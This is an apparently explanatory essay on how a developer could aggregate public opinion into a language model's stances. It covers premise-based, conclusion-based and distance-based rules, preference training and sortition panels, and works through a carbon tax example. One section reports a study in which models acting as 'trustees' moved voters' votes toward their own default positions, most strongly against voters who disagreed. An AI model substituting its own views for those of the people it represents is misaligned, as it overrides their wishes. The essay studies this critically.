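Suppose there are two premises, both true. If each voter's chance of being right about a premise is between 50% and 71%, a large electorate accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, which is the contradiction described earlier. A vote on the premises then gives the right answer, while a direct vote on the conclusion gives the wrong one.

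If the conclusion is false, both methods become reliable in large groups once voters are right more than half the time. The direct vote therefore does badly only when the conclusion is true, because it is biased towards no. The table gives the chance of reaching the right conclusion when there are two premises, each as likely to be true as false:

| Voters | Chance that a voter is right about a premise | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
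|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 67% | 70% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 75% |
| 101 | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the first row, the direct vote does slightly better. Hartmann and colleagues explain that, in small groups of barely competent voters, a false premise often wins a majority by chance. But this is weak support for the direct vote, since always rejecting the conclusion would be right 75% of the time. A national survey is large enough that this exception doesn't matter, and in an earlier version of their paper, Hartmann and colleagues recommend the premise-based procedure as the safest option for a plebiscite.

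That version also reports a result by Bovens and Rabinowicz, who made the same assumptions. Voting on the conclusion is sometimes better at getting the conclusion right, but voting on the premises is always better at getting both the premises and the conclusion right. Getting both right matters more for a model, which has to give reasons as well as conclusions. A model that opposes a useless tax on the false premise that emissions are harmless will mislead users about much else.

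Hartmann and colleagues also relaxed some of their assumptions. With 11 voters who were right 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure remained the better choice even when wrongly accepting the conclusion counted as twice as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Correlation between the premises changed the comparison only slightly. The researchers then calculated how well an ideal observer who knew the voters' competence and the prior probability of each premise could do. For typical values, the premise-based procedure did almost as well.

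They still assumed that voters make independent errors, which is the least realistic assumption for a national electorate. Millions of people get their information from the same few sources and can share the same mistake, and then polling more of them doesn't help. If the 62 voters who think a carbon tax would cut emissions faster are wrong, the premise-based procedure leads the model to support a useless policy that a direct vote would have rejected. This is a reason to let experts judge q, if they are less likely to share the error.

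Like Condorcet's jury theorem, all these calculations assume that there is a correct answer. There may not be one to the question of whether faster cuts are worth higher energy prices. The accuracy results therefore support asking about q separately, but they cannot show that the 68 voters who accept p are right.

Of the 65 opponents of the tax, 33 share the majority's values and oppose it only because they doubt that it would work. If every voter learned that the tax would cut emissions faster, and none changed her values, support would rise from 35 to 68. If they learned that it would not, support would fall to zero. So the premise-based procedure gives the model the stance that most voters would take if they knew the facts when the majority is right about q, and a stance that no informed voter would take when the majority is wrong.

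## What happens if the public decides only the conclusions?

Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the public votes only on the policy, not on the premises. In the carbon tax example, the model opposes the tax because 65 of the 100 voters do. It takes no stance on whether cutting emissions faster is worth higher energy prices (p) or on whether the tax would cut emissions faster (q).

This has some clear advantages. The model never goes against a majority on the tax itself, let alone a unanimous public. Nobody can gain by lying, because a dishonest vote on a single yes-or-no question can only help the side the voter disagrees with. The procedure also protects the natural habitat that a vote on reasons would have left unprotected.

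List links the procedure to a "minimal liberal" view of politics, on which a group should decide what to do and leave its members' reasons private. On this view, people who agree on a policy don't need collective reasons for it. They may also be unable to agree on any, because people often disagree more about reasons than about policies. Citizens can agree that people have inalienable rights, for example, without agreeing on where those rights come from. Collective reasons can also cause offence. If a legislature gave respect for God's creation as its reason for protecting a habitat, it might alienate atheists who would have voted for the protection.

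### Why a model needs reasons more than a ballot does

After a referendum, the government can act on the result without explaining it, and politicians and voters can give their own reasons. A language model can't leave the explaining to others, because its users will ask it why it opposes the carbon tax. A majority rejects each of the two objections it could give.

The model could give one reason with majority support, since all 65 opponents believe that at least one of the two conditions fails. But the public has no collective answer as to which one.

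The model will probably also take positions on the premises, even if the developer leaves them out of the vote. It has learned from its training text to answer questions about emissions and energy prices. If its answers match the majority's, it accepts p and q but opposes the tax, which is the original contradiction. If they don't, its training text, rather than the public's views, determines which premise it rejects.

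Conclusions alone also don't help a developer much with new questions. If a redesign convinced everyone that the tax would cut emissions faster, support would rise to 68, which a developer could predict from people's votes on the premises. A developer who knew only that 65 people opposed the old tax would have to run another poll, and users will ask about far more variants of each policy than anyone can poll.

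Another drawback is that a direct vote on factual questions is usually less reliable than a vote on the premises, as the earlier comparison showed.

### Policies can contradict one another

The conclusion-based procedure guarantees consistency only if the conclusions themselves cannot clash. With several policies on the agenda, they can. Suppose the government is considering a tougher emissions target, and everyone agrees that it should adopt the target only if it also adopts either the carbon tax or strict regulation of industry, since nothing else would meet it. The 33 voters who want faster cuts but doubt the tax now favour regulation:

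| Voters | Adopt the target | Introduce the tax | Regulate industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 33 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 32 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (68) | No (65) | No (67) |

A model that followed these votes would endorse the target and oppose both ways of meeting it. All three propositions are policies, and nobody voted on a reason. To avoid the contradiction, the developer would have to choose some policies to determine the others, just as a developer using the premise-based procedure has to choose premises over conclusions.

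The line between premises and conclusions is also hard to draw for a model. The claim that the tax would cut emissions faster is a premise in a debate about the tax but the conclusion of an economist's argument, and users can ask about it directly. If the developer treats everything a user might ask about as a conclusion, the procedure becomes majority voting on every proposition.

### Preference training as a vote on each answer

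Standard preference training works much like this. Raters compare complete answers to one prompt at a time. They don't vote separately on the reasons behind an answer, and nothing in the process connects their choices on different prompts. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warned in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that naive ways of combining people's judgments can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. How that could happen here depends on which voting rule the training implicitly applies.

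The developer first fits a reward model, a second model that learns to score replies. Most developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores *t* points higher than B, the chance is σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

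The survey by Halpern and co-authors presents a theorem that connects this model to a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The *Borda score* of an answer is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to an answer drawn at random from those under comparison. Suppose the developer knows what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer, and can give every answer any score at all. Then the scores that best fit the raters' choices rank the answers exactly by Borda score. The proof is short:

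1. At the best fit, no small change in answer A's score can improve the fit. Calculus turns this into an equation: Borda(A) equals the average of σ(score of A − score of Z), where Z is an answer drawn at random.
2. For fixed scores of the answers Z, this average rises whenever A's score rises.
3. An answer therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Borda scores favour answers that few people rank last. Suppose a prompt about the carbon tax has three possible answers, Yes, No and a balanced summary, each equally likely to come up in a comparison. The 65 opponents rank No first, the summary second and Yes last. The 35 supporters would rather the model didn't take sides, so they rank the summary first, Yes second and No last. Averaged over comparisons with the other two answers, the summary wins 67.5% of the time, No 65% and Yes 17.5%. The reward model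 therefore scores the summary highest, even though 65 of the 100 raters prefer No to it. If the developer removed Yes from the comparisons, No would win.

With only two answers, the theorem gives majority rule. Let *P* be the share of raters who prefer Yes to No, and let *d* be the share of draws that produce Yes. An answer compared with itself counts as half a win.

- Borda(Yes) = *d*/2 + (1 − *d*)*P*
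- Borda(No) = (1 − *d*)/2 + *d*(1 − *P*)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *P* − ½, whatever the value of *d*. So Yes gets the higher score exactly when a majority prefers it. The best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), which gives these results for the carbon tax electorate:

| Prompt | Raters who prefer Yes | Score of Yes minus score of No |
|---|---|---|
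| Are faster cuts worth higher energy prices? | 68% | +0.75 |
| Would a carbon tax cut emissions faster? | 62% | +0.49 |
| Should the government introduce the tax? | 35% | −0.62 |

The reward model gives its highest scores to Yes, Yes and No, the same contradictory combination as before. More ratings would only make each score more certain.

Changing the voting rule within each prompt doesn't remove the contradiction. Halpern and co-authors note that many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair of answers to a single majority label, which produces the *Copeland rule*. This rule ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes. They also describe Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the scores and trains a model to win pairwise comparisons against any alternative model. In the example with the balanced summary, both methods would choose No. But when the only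 answers are Yes and No, both choose the majority's answer, so they reproduce the contradiction too.

The proposals of Conitzer and colleagues have the same limitation. In one, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before training. In another, the system simulates a vote by a representative population each time a user sends a prompt. Both would make the aggregation more transparent, but a vote on one prompt contains no information about the answers to any other. The same is true when a developer uses people's rankings of answers to revise a written specification, unless someone compares the results across prompts.

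### From the scores to the trained model

The theorem describes only the scores from an ideal reward model. The developer still has to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal result given by Halpern and co-authors, training with two possible answers multiplies the model's original odds of answering Yes by (*P*/(1 − *P*)) to the power *β*, where a larger *β* means that the developer pushes harder towards high scores.

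If the model starts out equally likely to answer Yes or No to each of the three questions and *β* is 1, it ends up answering Yes 68%, 62% and 35% of the time, the same shares as the voters. If it answers each question separately, its three answers contradict one another about 48% of the time. If *β* is 5 and it still answers separately, it gives the majority's answer to each question at least 92% of the time, and its answers contradict one another about 86% of the time.

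The raters determine which way training pushes the model, but its final answers also depend on where it started. A model that originally supported the tax in 90% of its answers would still support it in 83% after training with *β* at 1, even though 65 raters preferred No. The majority's answer would become the more common one only if *β* exceeded about 3.5.

The other idealisation is that every answer gets its own independent score. A real reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters to score any answer to any prompt, so the scores for linked prompts can affect one another. In an extreme case, the reward model might learn only how far to favour the answer friendlier to climate policy, and have to use the same gap for all three carbon tax prompts. The best fit would match the average level of support, 55%. The model would therefore learn to answer Yes to all three questions,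 which is consistent but goes against the 65 people who oppose the tax.

Nobody chose that outcome, and it depends on how often each prompt appears. If the tax question comes up three times as often as each of the others, average support falls to 47%, and the model learns to answer No to all three. Those answers are also consistent, but only 5 of the 100 voters hold those views. Real networks have billions of parameters and could learn a different gap for each question, so the contradiction could return.

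Sharing parameters can also break guarantees that the ideal reward model provides. When every answer has its own score, an answer that all raters prefer to another always scores higher. Suppose instead that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, such as its length or tone. Halpern and co-authors report a theorem that, for some features and some populations of raters, the reward model then gives a higher score to an answer that every rater considers worse. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry and many other ways of fitting the weights.

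This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons together. The fit depends most on comparisons that are numerous or involve large differences in features, and unanimous comparisons may be few and involve small differences. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward model has preserved even its raters' unanimous verdicts, so shared parameters are not a dependable way to make a model's stances consistent.

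### Changing whose ratings count

Much recent work on making preference training more democratic concerns the choice of raters. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies called *sortition*, which selects people by lottery so that the group matches the population on chosen characteristics. They started with 1,394 people who had rated replies in PRISM, a public dataset that also records the raters' demographics. They then trained versions of Meta's Llama models on different sets of ratings:

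- The *Hard Panel* used only the ratings of 145 people, whom a lottery picked to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.
- The *Soft Panel* used everyone's ratings, but weighted each person by their chance of selection in that lottery.
- A third version used the 230 people whom PRISM itself marks as a representative American sample.
- A fourth used all the ratings without weights.

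To compare the results, Sana and colleagues used a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters. The average score can range from 0 (always last) to 4 (always first).

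| Training data | Raters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 2.01 |
| All ratings | 1,394 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel's answers beat those of the model trained on all ratings 61.8% of the time, compared with only 52.0% for the Soft Panel's. This difference makes it less likely that representativeness explains the gains. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of the Hard Panel's objective over every panel the lottery could have drawn. If the gains came from matching the population, the Soft Panel should have shared most of them.

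The panel may have been a lucky draw, since the researchers trained on only one. The smaller datasets were also repeated more, because all the models trained for the same number of steps. Each Hard Panel rating came up about 20 times, compared with twice for ratings in the full set. When the researchers reran the two small datasets with fewer steps, they found the same order with slightly smaller gaps, which makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, which also weakens the claim to represent Americans.

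A perfectly representative panel can still have contradictory majorities. If all 100 voters in the carbon tax example were raters, the panel would match the electorate exactly and have the same contradiction. Correcting a biased sample can even create a contradiction. Suppose that supporters of the tax were twice as likely as other voters to become raters. They would make up 52% of the raters, and majorities of the raters would consistently accept p, q and the tax. Reweighting the raters to match the public would restore the majority against the tax, which contradicts the majorities for p and q.

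In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues replaced human raters with a simulated citizens' assembly. They paired outcomes from a pool of 373, such as the United States adopting a national carbon tax, to make 12,746 questions asking which of two outcomes was better. For each question, they used a Llama model to simulate six citizens, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details from US census data. They then trained a smaller Llama model to match the share of the six who chose each outcome. On questions held back from training, the smaller model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

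This was an assembly only in a loose sense, because the simulated citizens voted without discussing anything and the researchers assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. Six voters are also a small sample. If 65% of a population opposes a policy, a majority of six randomly chosen people will oppose it only about 65% of the time. They will split evenly about 24% of the time, and a majority will support the policy about 12% of the time. Each question also had its own six citizens, so the majorities on two linked questions came from different people and could conflict by chance alone.

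Neither project tested whether the trained model's stances on linked issues were consistent. Sana and colleagues had each answer ranked on its own merits, so a model could score well on two questions with answers that contradicted each other. *Utility Engineering* tests a different kind of coherence, which is whether a model's preferences are complete (it can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (they don't run in a circle). In the largest models, preferences ran in a circle for fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes.

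Those tests measured the models' original preferences, before the assembly changed them. They also wouldn't detect the carbon tax contradiction. A model can rank every outcome in a single order, with "no carbon tax" above "carbon tax", and still accept the two premises that together require the tax.

### Following voters' views or judging their interests

All these methods try to reproduce what people say they want. Political theorists call a representative who does this a *delegate*, in contrast to a *trustee*, who uses their own judgment about what would be good for the people they represent. A developer troubled by contradictory majorities might be tempted to make the model a trustee and let it work out which position would serve the public best.

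Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters with biographies written by GPT-4o. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well each voter would fare in the short and long term if they voted yes or no, then chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers also recorded each model's position on the policy when it had no voter to represent.

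On contested policies, a trustee that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own default stance:

| Model | Votes that match the model's default, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Agreement with the default changed most among voters who disagreed with the models to begin with. It rose from 19% to 62% among Republicans and fell slightly among Democrats, from 92% to 86%. Among voters earning under $50,000, it rose from 54% to 76%. The average vote for more immigration went from 59% to 92%.

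The trustee did better on questions where experts largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food. Republicans' votes matched the expert view 68% of the time under the delegate and 87% under the trustee. This gives some support to letting informed judgment correct voters' factual errors, such as a mistaken belief about whether a carbon tax would cut emissions. But the models' defaults matched the expert view on all of these policies, so the trustee may have been voting for its own default rather than weighing the evidence well. The voters were also invented, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether either role served any real person.

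The results also show what can happen when a developer collects conclusions from the public and leaves the model to supply the reasoning. The model's own defaults can then influence that reasoning, and they work most strongly against the voters who share them least.

A trustee might still make contradictory majorities less common. On universal healthcare, for example, three of the four models, voting as trustees, cast their own default vote for all 100 voters. Near-unanimous majorities contain almost the same voters, so they rarely contradict one another as long as the model's defaults are consistent. But the disagreement disappears only because the model has replaced the voters' views with something close to its own.

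## What happens if the model takes the consistent position closest to public opinion?

Voting only on the premises or only on the carbon tax leaves out people's views on the other. A *distance-based rule* counts every answer by selecting the complete and consistent judgment set that has the least total disagreement with all the voters' views.

The usual measure of disagreement is the *Hamming distance*, the number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ. Someone who accepts p, q and r and someone who accepts only p differ on q and r, so the distance between them is 2. If H(*J*, *J*ᵢ) is the distance between a judgment set *J* and the views of voter *i*, the rule picks the *J* that minimises H(*J*, *J*₁) + … + H(*J*, *J*ₙ). *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints* (Endriss, 2018) lists several names for this rule, including the median rule, the prototype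 rule and the Kemeny rule, the last named after a similar method for combining rankings.

In the carbon tax example, p is the claim that faster cuts in emissions are worth higher energy prices, q that the tax would cut emissions faster, and r that the government should introduce it. The table shows how many stances each group of voters would disagree with:

| Model's stances | 35 who accept all three | 33 who accept only p | 27 who accept only q | 5 who reject all three | Average per voter |
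|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.35 |
| p, not-q, not-r | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.29 |
| not-p, q, not-r | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| not-p, not-q, not-r | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.65 |

The second row has the lowest average. So the model opposes the tax and tells users that the tax would not cut emissions faster, although 62 of the 100 voters think it would.

The contradictory majority positions (p, q and not-r) would average only 1.05 disagreements per voter, but the rule doesn't allow them. To be consistent, the model must side with a minority on at least one proposition, and siding with the largest minority adds the least disagreement. Since 38 voters reject q, 35 accept r and 32 reject p, the model rejects q.

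This calculation uses only the total vote on each proposition, so a developer could apply the rule to ordinary opinion polls that put each question to a different group of people, as long as it knew how the propositions were linked. The premise-based procedure has the same advantage.

But a small change in opinion can reverse the model's position. If two of the 33 voters who accept only p became convinced that the tax would work, and so supported it, the model would switch from opposing the tax as useless to supporting it as effective. Polling error could cause the same switch. In a random sample of 1,000 people from a large public with these views, supporters of the tax would outnumber those who reject q about 13% of the time, and the model would then support the tax.

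### From merging databases to merging opinions

The method comes from *belief merging*, a branch of computer science that studies how to combine conflicting information from sources such as databases, sensors and experts. The merged information must satisfy *integrity constraints*, conditions imposed from outside the sources. For example, a hospital that merges two sets of patient records might require each patient to have exactly one date of birth.

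Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed the field's standard framework around 2000. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, set out its nine requirements, which include these:

- The result must satisfy the constraints.
- If the sources are compatible with one another and with the constraints, the result must keep everything they contain.
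- When there are only two sources, neither may have priority.
- If two groups of sources would separately lead to some of the same outcomes, merging all the sources must lead to exactly those outcomes.
- If a stricter constraint still permits an outcome that was already chosen, that outcome must remain chosen.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that every method meeting all nine requirements ranks the possible states of affairs by how well they fit the sources, then selects the best of those that the constraints permit. Minimising the total Hamming distance is one such method.

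Pigozzi (2006) brought the approach to judgment aggregation in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*. She argued that paradoxical outcomes arise only because inconsistent judgments are left among the possible results. An integrity constraint rules them out, and in a court the legal doctrine can serve as that constraint.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the contract case with three judges. The contradictory majority findings have three disagreements in total with the individual judges' findings, but they violate the doctrine. Of the four outcomes the doctrine permits, one is for the plaintiff on both issues and on liability, and two are for the plaintiff on only one issue and against liability. Each of these three has four disagreements, while rejecting everything has five. The rule therefore removes the contradiction but leaves a three-way tie that doesn't settle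 whether the defendant is liable.

Belief merging also suits surveys because it does not require each respondent's answers to satisfy the constraints. A developer can keep the answers of a respondent who accepts p and q but rejects r. Her answers differ by one stance from each of the three leading packages, so they don't favour any of the three. A respondent with no opinion on a proposition adds no disagreement on it.

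### Fixing the facts before counting the votes

In the carbon tax example, the model denies that the tax would cut emissions faster because the minority who deny this is larger than the minority who favour the tax. This comparison has nothing to do with emissions. If there is strong evidence for q, the developer can make q an integrity constraint, so that the model accepts it whatever the public thinks.

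Endriss distinguishes a *rationality constraint*, which limits the views that individuals may hold, from a *feasibility constraint*, which limits the positions that the group may adopt. He imagines a five-member town council voting on whether to refurbish a school, hold a summer festival and build a car park. The budget cannot cover all three, but the councillors judge each project on its merits, so a councillor can rationally recommend all three. Endriss treats recommending nothing as irrational, however, because each councillor wants to please somebody.

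The school gets four votes and the other projects get three each, so majorities approve more than the town can afford. The school with the festival and the school with the car park tie as the affordable packages with the most agreement.

The agreed link between p, q and r constrains both the voters and the model. If the developer fixes q by evidence, that constraint applies only to the model. The 38 voters who reject q keep their votes on p and r. Two packages remain, because p and r must now stand or fall together:

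| Model's stances | Average disagreements on p and r |
|---|---|
| p, q, r | 0.97 |
| not-p, q, not-r | 1.03 |

The model now supports the tax, because the 68 voters who accept p outnumber the 65 who reject r. If the evidence had shown that the tax wouldn't work, the model would have kept its original stances.

Majority voting can't reliably satisfy such a constraint, even on a very simple agenda. Endriss proves that it guarantees feasible positions only if every set of positions that meets the constraints on individuals also meets the constraints on the group. Otherwise, all the voters might share a view that the developer has ruled out, and the majority would adopt it.

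Fixing the model's position on q only partly corrects for the public's mistake. The rule still counts the votes of the 33 people who oppose the tax only because they think it would not work, even though the developer has rejected their reason. If they accepted the evidence, the tax would win easily. A developer could check this by asking people whether the government should introduce the tax if it would cut emissions faster.

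It also matters whether the evidence arrives before or after aggregation. *Dynamic rationality* requires the result to be the same whether people revise their own judgments before aggregation or the group revises its collective judgment afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dietrich and List (2024) proved an impossibility theorem for this requirement too.

The two can differ in the carbon tax example. If all the voters learn q and keep their values, the public supports the tax by 68 to 32. But suppose the developer first gives the model its stances p, not-q and not-r, and the model then learns q. It must either support the tax or stop believing that faster cuts are worth the price. Both options change two stances, so they are tied on Hamming distance. The vote counts would break the tie, but the model's stances don't include them. It would be safer for the developer to keep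 the original survey and aggregate it again than to let the model revise its own positions.

This gives considerable power to whoever decides that a factual question is settled, just as experts have power when they control a factual premise. But otherwise the model's beliefs about emissions would depend on the relative size of two minorities.

### How the choice of questions changes the answer

The Hamming distance gives every proposition the same weight, so a subject counts for more if the developer asks more questions about it. Suppose the survey asks whether a carbon tax would cut emissions faster, and later whether emissions would fall sooner with a carbon tax. Every voter gives the same answer both times. The table shows the average disagreements for the three leading packages:

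| Survey | p, q, r | p, not-q, not-r | not-p, q, not-r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks each question once | 1.35 | **1.29** | 1.41 |
| Asks q twice | **1.73** | 1.91 | 1.79 |
| Asks q and r twice each | 2.38 | 2.26 | **2.14** |

Asking q twice makes the model support the tax. If the survey also asks r twice, the model opposes the tax on the ground that faster cuts are not worth the price. Whoever writes the questionnaire can get any of the three packages without changing anyone's mind. Exact repetition does not affect the premise-based procedure, since a second vote on q would have the same result as the first.

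Repeating survey questions can even make the model take a position that the whole public opposes. Take the earlier case of a policy with three conditions, where a different third of the voters rejects each condition and everyone therefore opposes the policy. If there are 90 voters and the survey asks each question once, rejecting one of the conditions adds 30 disagreements and supporting the policy adds 90, so the model rejects a condition and opposes the policy. But if the survey asks about each condition in four different wordings, rejecting one adds 120 disagreements. Supporting the policy still adds 90, so the model supports it.

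Leaving a question out can matter as much as repeating one. Everaere and colleagues describe four people who each believe that a different one of four possible states of the world is real. If the agenda mentions only three of the states, majorities reject all three, which implies that the fourth is real. If the agenda includes the fourth, a majority rejects that too, so the majority positions are inconsistent and give no reason to choose one state over another. Similarly, a developer who asked about only three of four rival climate policies might unintentionally commit the model to the fourth.

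Users of a language model can raise the same point in thousands of ways, so there is no natural list of questions. A developer could group questions that have the same meaning and give each group a fixed weight. This would stop accidental repetition from deciding the result, but somebody would still have to choose the weights. For instance, giving r twice the weight of p or q has the same effect as asking about the tax twice.

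Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, trace the problem to the Hamming distance. Take two people who both accept p. One also accepts q and r, while the other rejects both. Their Hamming distance is 2. But given that they agree on p, disagreeing about q forces them to disagree about r, so Duddy and Piggins argue that the two disagreements should count as one.

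Their alternative is the smallest number of steps needed to turn one judgment set into the other. Two consistent sets are one step apart if no third consistent set lies between them. A set lies between two others if, on every proposition, it agrees with at least one of them. Going from {p, q, r} to {p, not-q, not-r} takes one step. Going from {p, not-q, not-r} to {not-p, q, not-r} takes two, because {not-p, not-q, not-r} lies between them.

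With this measure, {p, q, r} has an average distance of 0.70 in the carbon tax example and the next closest position has 0.94, so the model supports the tax. Repeating q exactly makes no difference because it adds no steps.

Duddy and Piggins show that, on an agenda like this one, their measure gives the same result as the premise-based procedure. Removing the double counting therefore means that the votes on the tax no longer affect the result. This is reasonable if people's opinions about the tax simply follow from their opinions about p and q. But some of the 65 opponents may be surer of their opposition than of their reasons, and the original rule gives that opposition some weight. The two methods can differ on other agendas, for example when the third proposition is that p and q are either both true or both false.

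### Other ways to find the closest position

If the model minimises total disagreement, small gains for many people can outweigh a large disagreement with a few. An alternative, known as *minimax*, is to minimise the largest disagreement any voter has with the model. In the carbon tax example, five voters disagree with the model on all three propositions if it supports the tax, and the 35 supporters do if it rejects all three. Under the other two packages, no voter disagrees on more than two. These packages tie and both oppose the tax, so minimax settles the model's position on the tax but not whether its reason is the price or the policy's ineffectiveness.

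Minimax has an egalitarian appeal in a small group, such as three friends choosing a present, but it is much less attractive for an electorate. A single voter who rejected p, q and r would stop the model from supporting the tax, even if most of the country supported it. On a long agenda, the method may not distinguish between packages at all. With ten unconnected propositions and at least one voter for every combination of answers, every package has a voter who disagrees with all of it, so all 1,024 packages tie.

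A refinement called *leximax* breaks some of these ties by choosing the package that gives the fewest people the largest disagreement. If those numbers are equal, it compares the numbers for the next largest disagreement, and so on. Both tied packages leave some voters with two disagreements: 62 voters if the model rejects q and 68 if it rejects p. Leximax therefore rejects q, the same result as minimising the total.

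In *Methods for distance based judgment aggregation* (2009), Miller and Osherson compared four methods. *Prototype* minimises the total distance to the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the others:

- *Endpoint* starts from the contradictory majority positions and finds the nearest consistent package.
- *Full* changes as few of the voters' answers as possible until the majority positions are consistent, while keeping each voter consistent.
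- *Output* does the same but allows the changed voters to be inconsistent.

With the Hamming distance, Endpoint gives a three-way tie in the carbon tax example, because reversing any one of the three majority positions removes the contradiction. Endpoint doesn't take the size of each majority into account. Endriss's handbook chapter gives an example with 21 judges in which Endpoint reverses one majority of 20 to 1 instead of two majorities of 11 to 10, so the group accepts a claim that only one judge believes.

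Full and Output both lead the model to reject q:

| Majority to reverse | Answers changed under Full | Answers changed under Output |
|---|---|---|
| q | 13 | 13 |
| r | 32 | 16 |
| p | 19 | 19 |

For example, the tax needs 16 more supporters to win a majority. Under Full, each of them must also accept the premise they had rejected, which doubles the number of changes. This puts the tax at a disadvantage, which seems hard to justify because 16 people must change their minds either way.

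Finally, the *drastic distance* between two judgment sets is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ at all. Minimising the total distance to the voters means adopting the most common judgment set. Here that is {p, q, r}, which 35 voters hold, so the model supports the tax. On an agenda of hundreds of propositions, this method would be close to useless, because hardly any two people would agree on everything.

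The reasonable measures of closeness therefore lead to different answers to the main political question in the example. A developer that promises to adopt the position closest to public opinion hasn't settled that question unless it also says which measure it will use.

### Majority rule where possible

Minimising the total Hamming distance is a natural successor to majority voting because it adopts the majority positions whenever they are consistent. Everaere and colleagues call this property *majority preservation*. It holds because taking the majority's side on any single proposition minimises the number of people who disagree, so taking it on every proposition gives the smallest total distance.

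In the voting-age example, the rule therefore favours a voting age of 16 in local elections only. Adopting the most common package would have meant rejecting 16 everywhere, even though 12 of the 20 voters wanted it in local elections. A developer could use majority voting as usual and calculate distances only when the majorities contradict one another.

Dietrich and List point out that distance-based rules satisfy five of the six conditions in their 2026 theorem, all except independence, provided the distance is well behaved. Suppose that 7 of the 33 voters who accept only p start rejecting it. Nobody changes their view of q, which still has 62 supporters. But more people now reject p than reject q, so the model switches from denying that the tax would work to accepting that it would.

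Everaere and colleagues think this is right. In one of their examples, a proposition gets four of six votes in each of two groups. In the first group, the majority positions contradict one another and this proposition has the weakest support, so it is the obvious one to drop. In the second group, the majority positions are consistent, so there is no reason to drop it. A rule based only on the votes on that proposition would have to treat both groups alike.

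Losing independence exposes the rule to strategic voting, but a voter can never get her own complete package adopted by lying if an honest answer would have failed. An honest answer favors her package over any rival by the full distance between the two. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), no other answer can favor it more. Lying can benefit her only by producing a compromise that she prefers to the result of answering honestly.

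That is still enough to cause trouble, especially when people care about one issue more than the others. In the earlier case, evidence has fixed q and the model supports the tax. If 4 of the 33 voters who accept p but oppose the tax falsely deny p, support for p falls from 68 to 64. This is fewer than the 65 votes against the tax, so the model now opposes it. Defeating the tax this way took 19 lies under the premise-based procedure.

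The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that merging methods based on the drastic distance can't be manipulated, but this depends on what voters want. In the original example, 3 of the 27 voters who accept only q could claim to accept only p. The p-only package would then have 36 supporters against 35 for {p, q, r}, and the model would oppose the tax. The 3 voters would get what they wanted if their aim was to stop the tax, though they would gain nothing if they cared only about having their exact views adopted.

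A developer also needs a way to break ties. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) describes the rule as *irresolute*, meaning that it can return several packages. Exact ties are unlikely in a large survey, but the leading packages may well differ by less than the sampling error. In those cases the data do not clearly identify a winner, and the developer's method of choosing between the packages may decide the model's politics. It would be better to announce the tie-breaking rule before the survey than after it.

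### Can a computer find the closest position?

With three propositions, we can compare the four consistent packages by hand. Three hundred logically independent propositions would have 2³⁰⁰ consistent packages, or about 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one at a time.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), by Endriss, Grandi and Porello, compares how much computation different rules require. The time needed for majority voting, other quota rules and the premise-based procedure grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so a computer can usually handle large cases.

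The distance-based rule is much harder to compute. A computer can search for the winner by repeatedly checking whether any consistent package has a total distance of at most *K*, using a different *K* each time. Each check can halve the range of possible totals. With 1,000 voters and 300 propositions, the total is at most 300,000, so 19 checks would identify the minimum. A few more would show which stances can appear in a winning package. But no known method can do these checks quickly in every case.

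The overall problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could consult an imaginary device that answers NP-complete questions. The number of questions may grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

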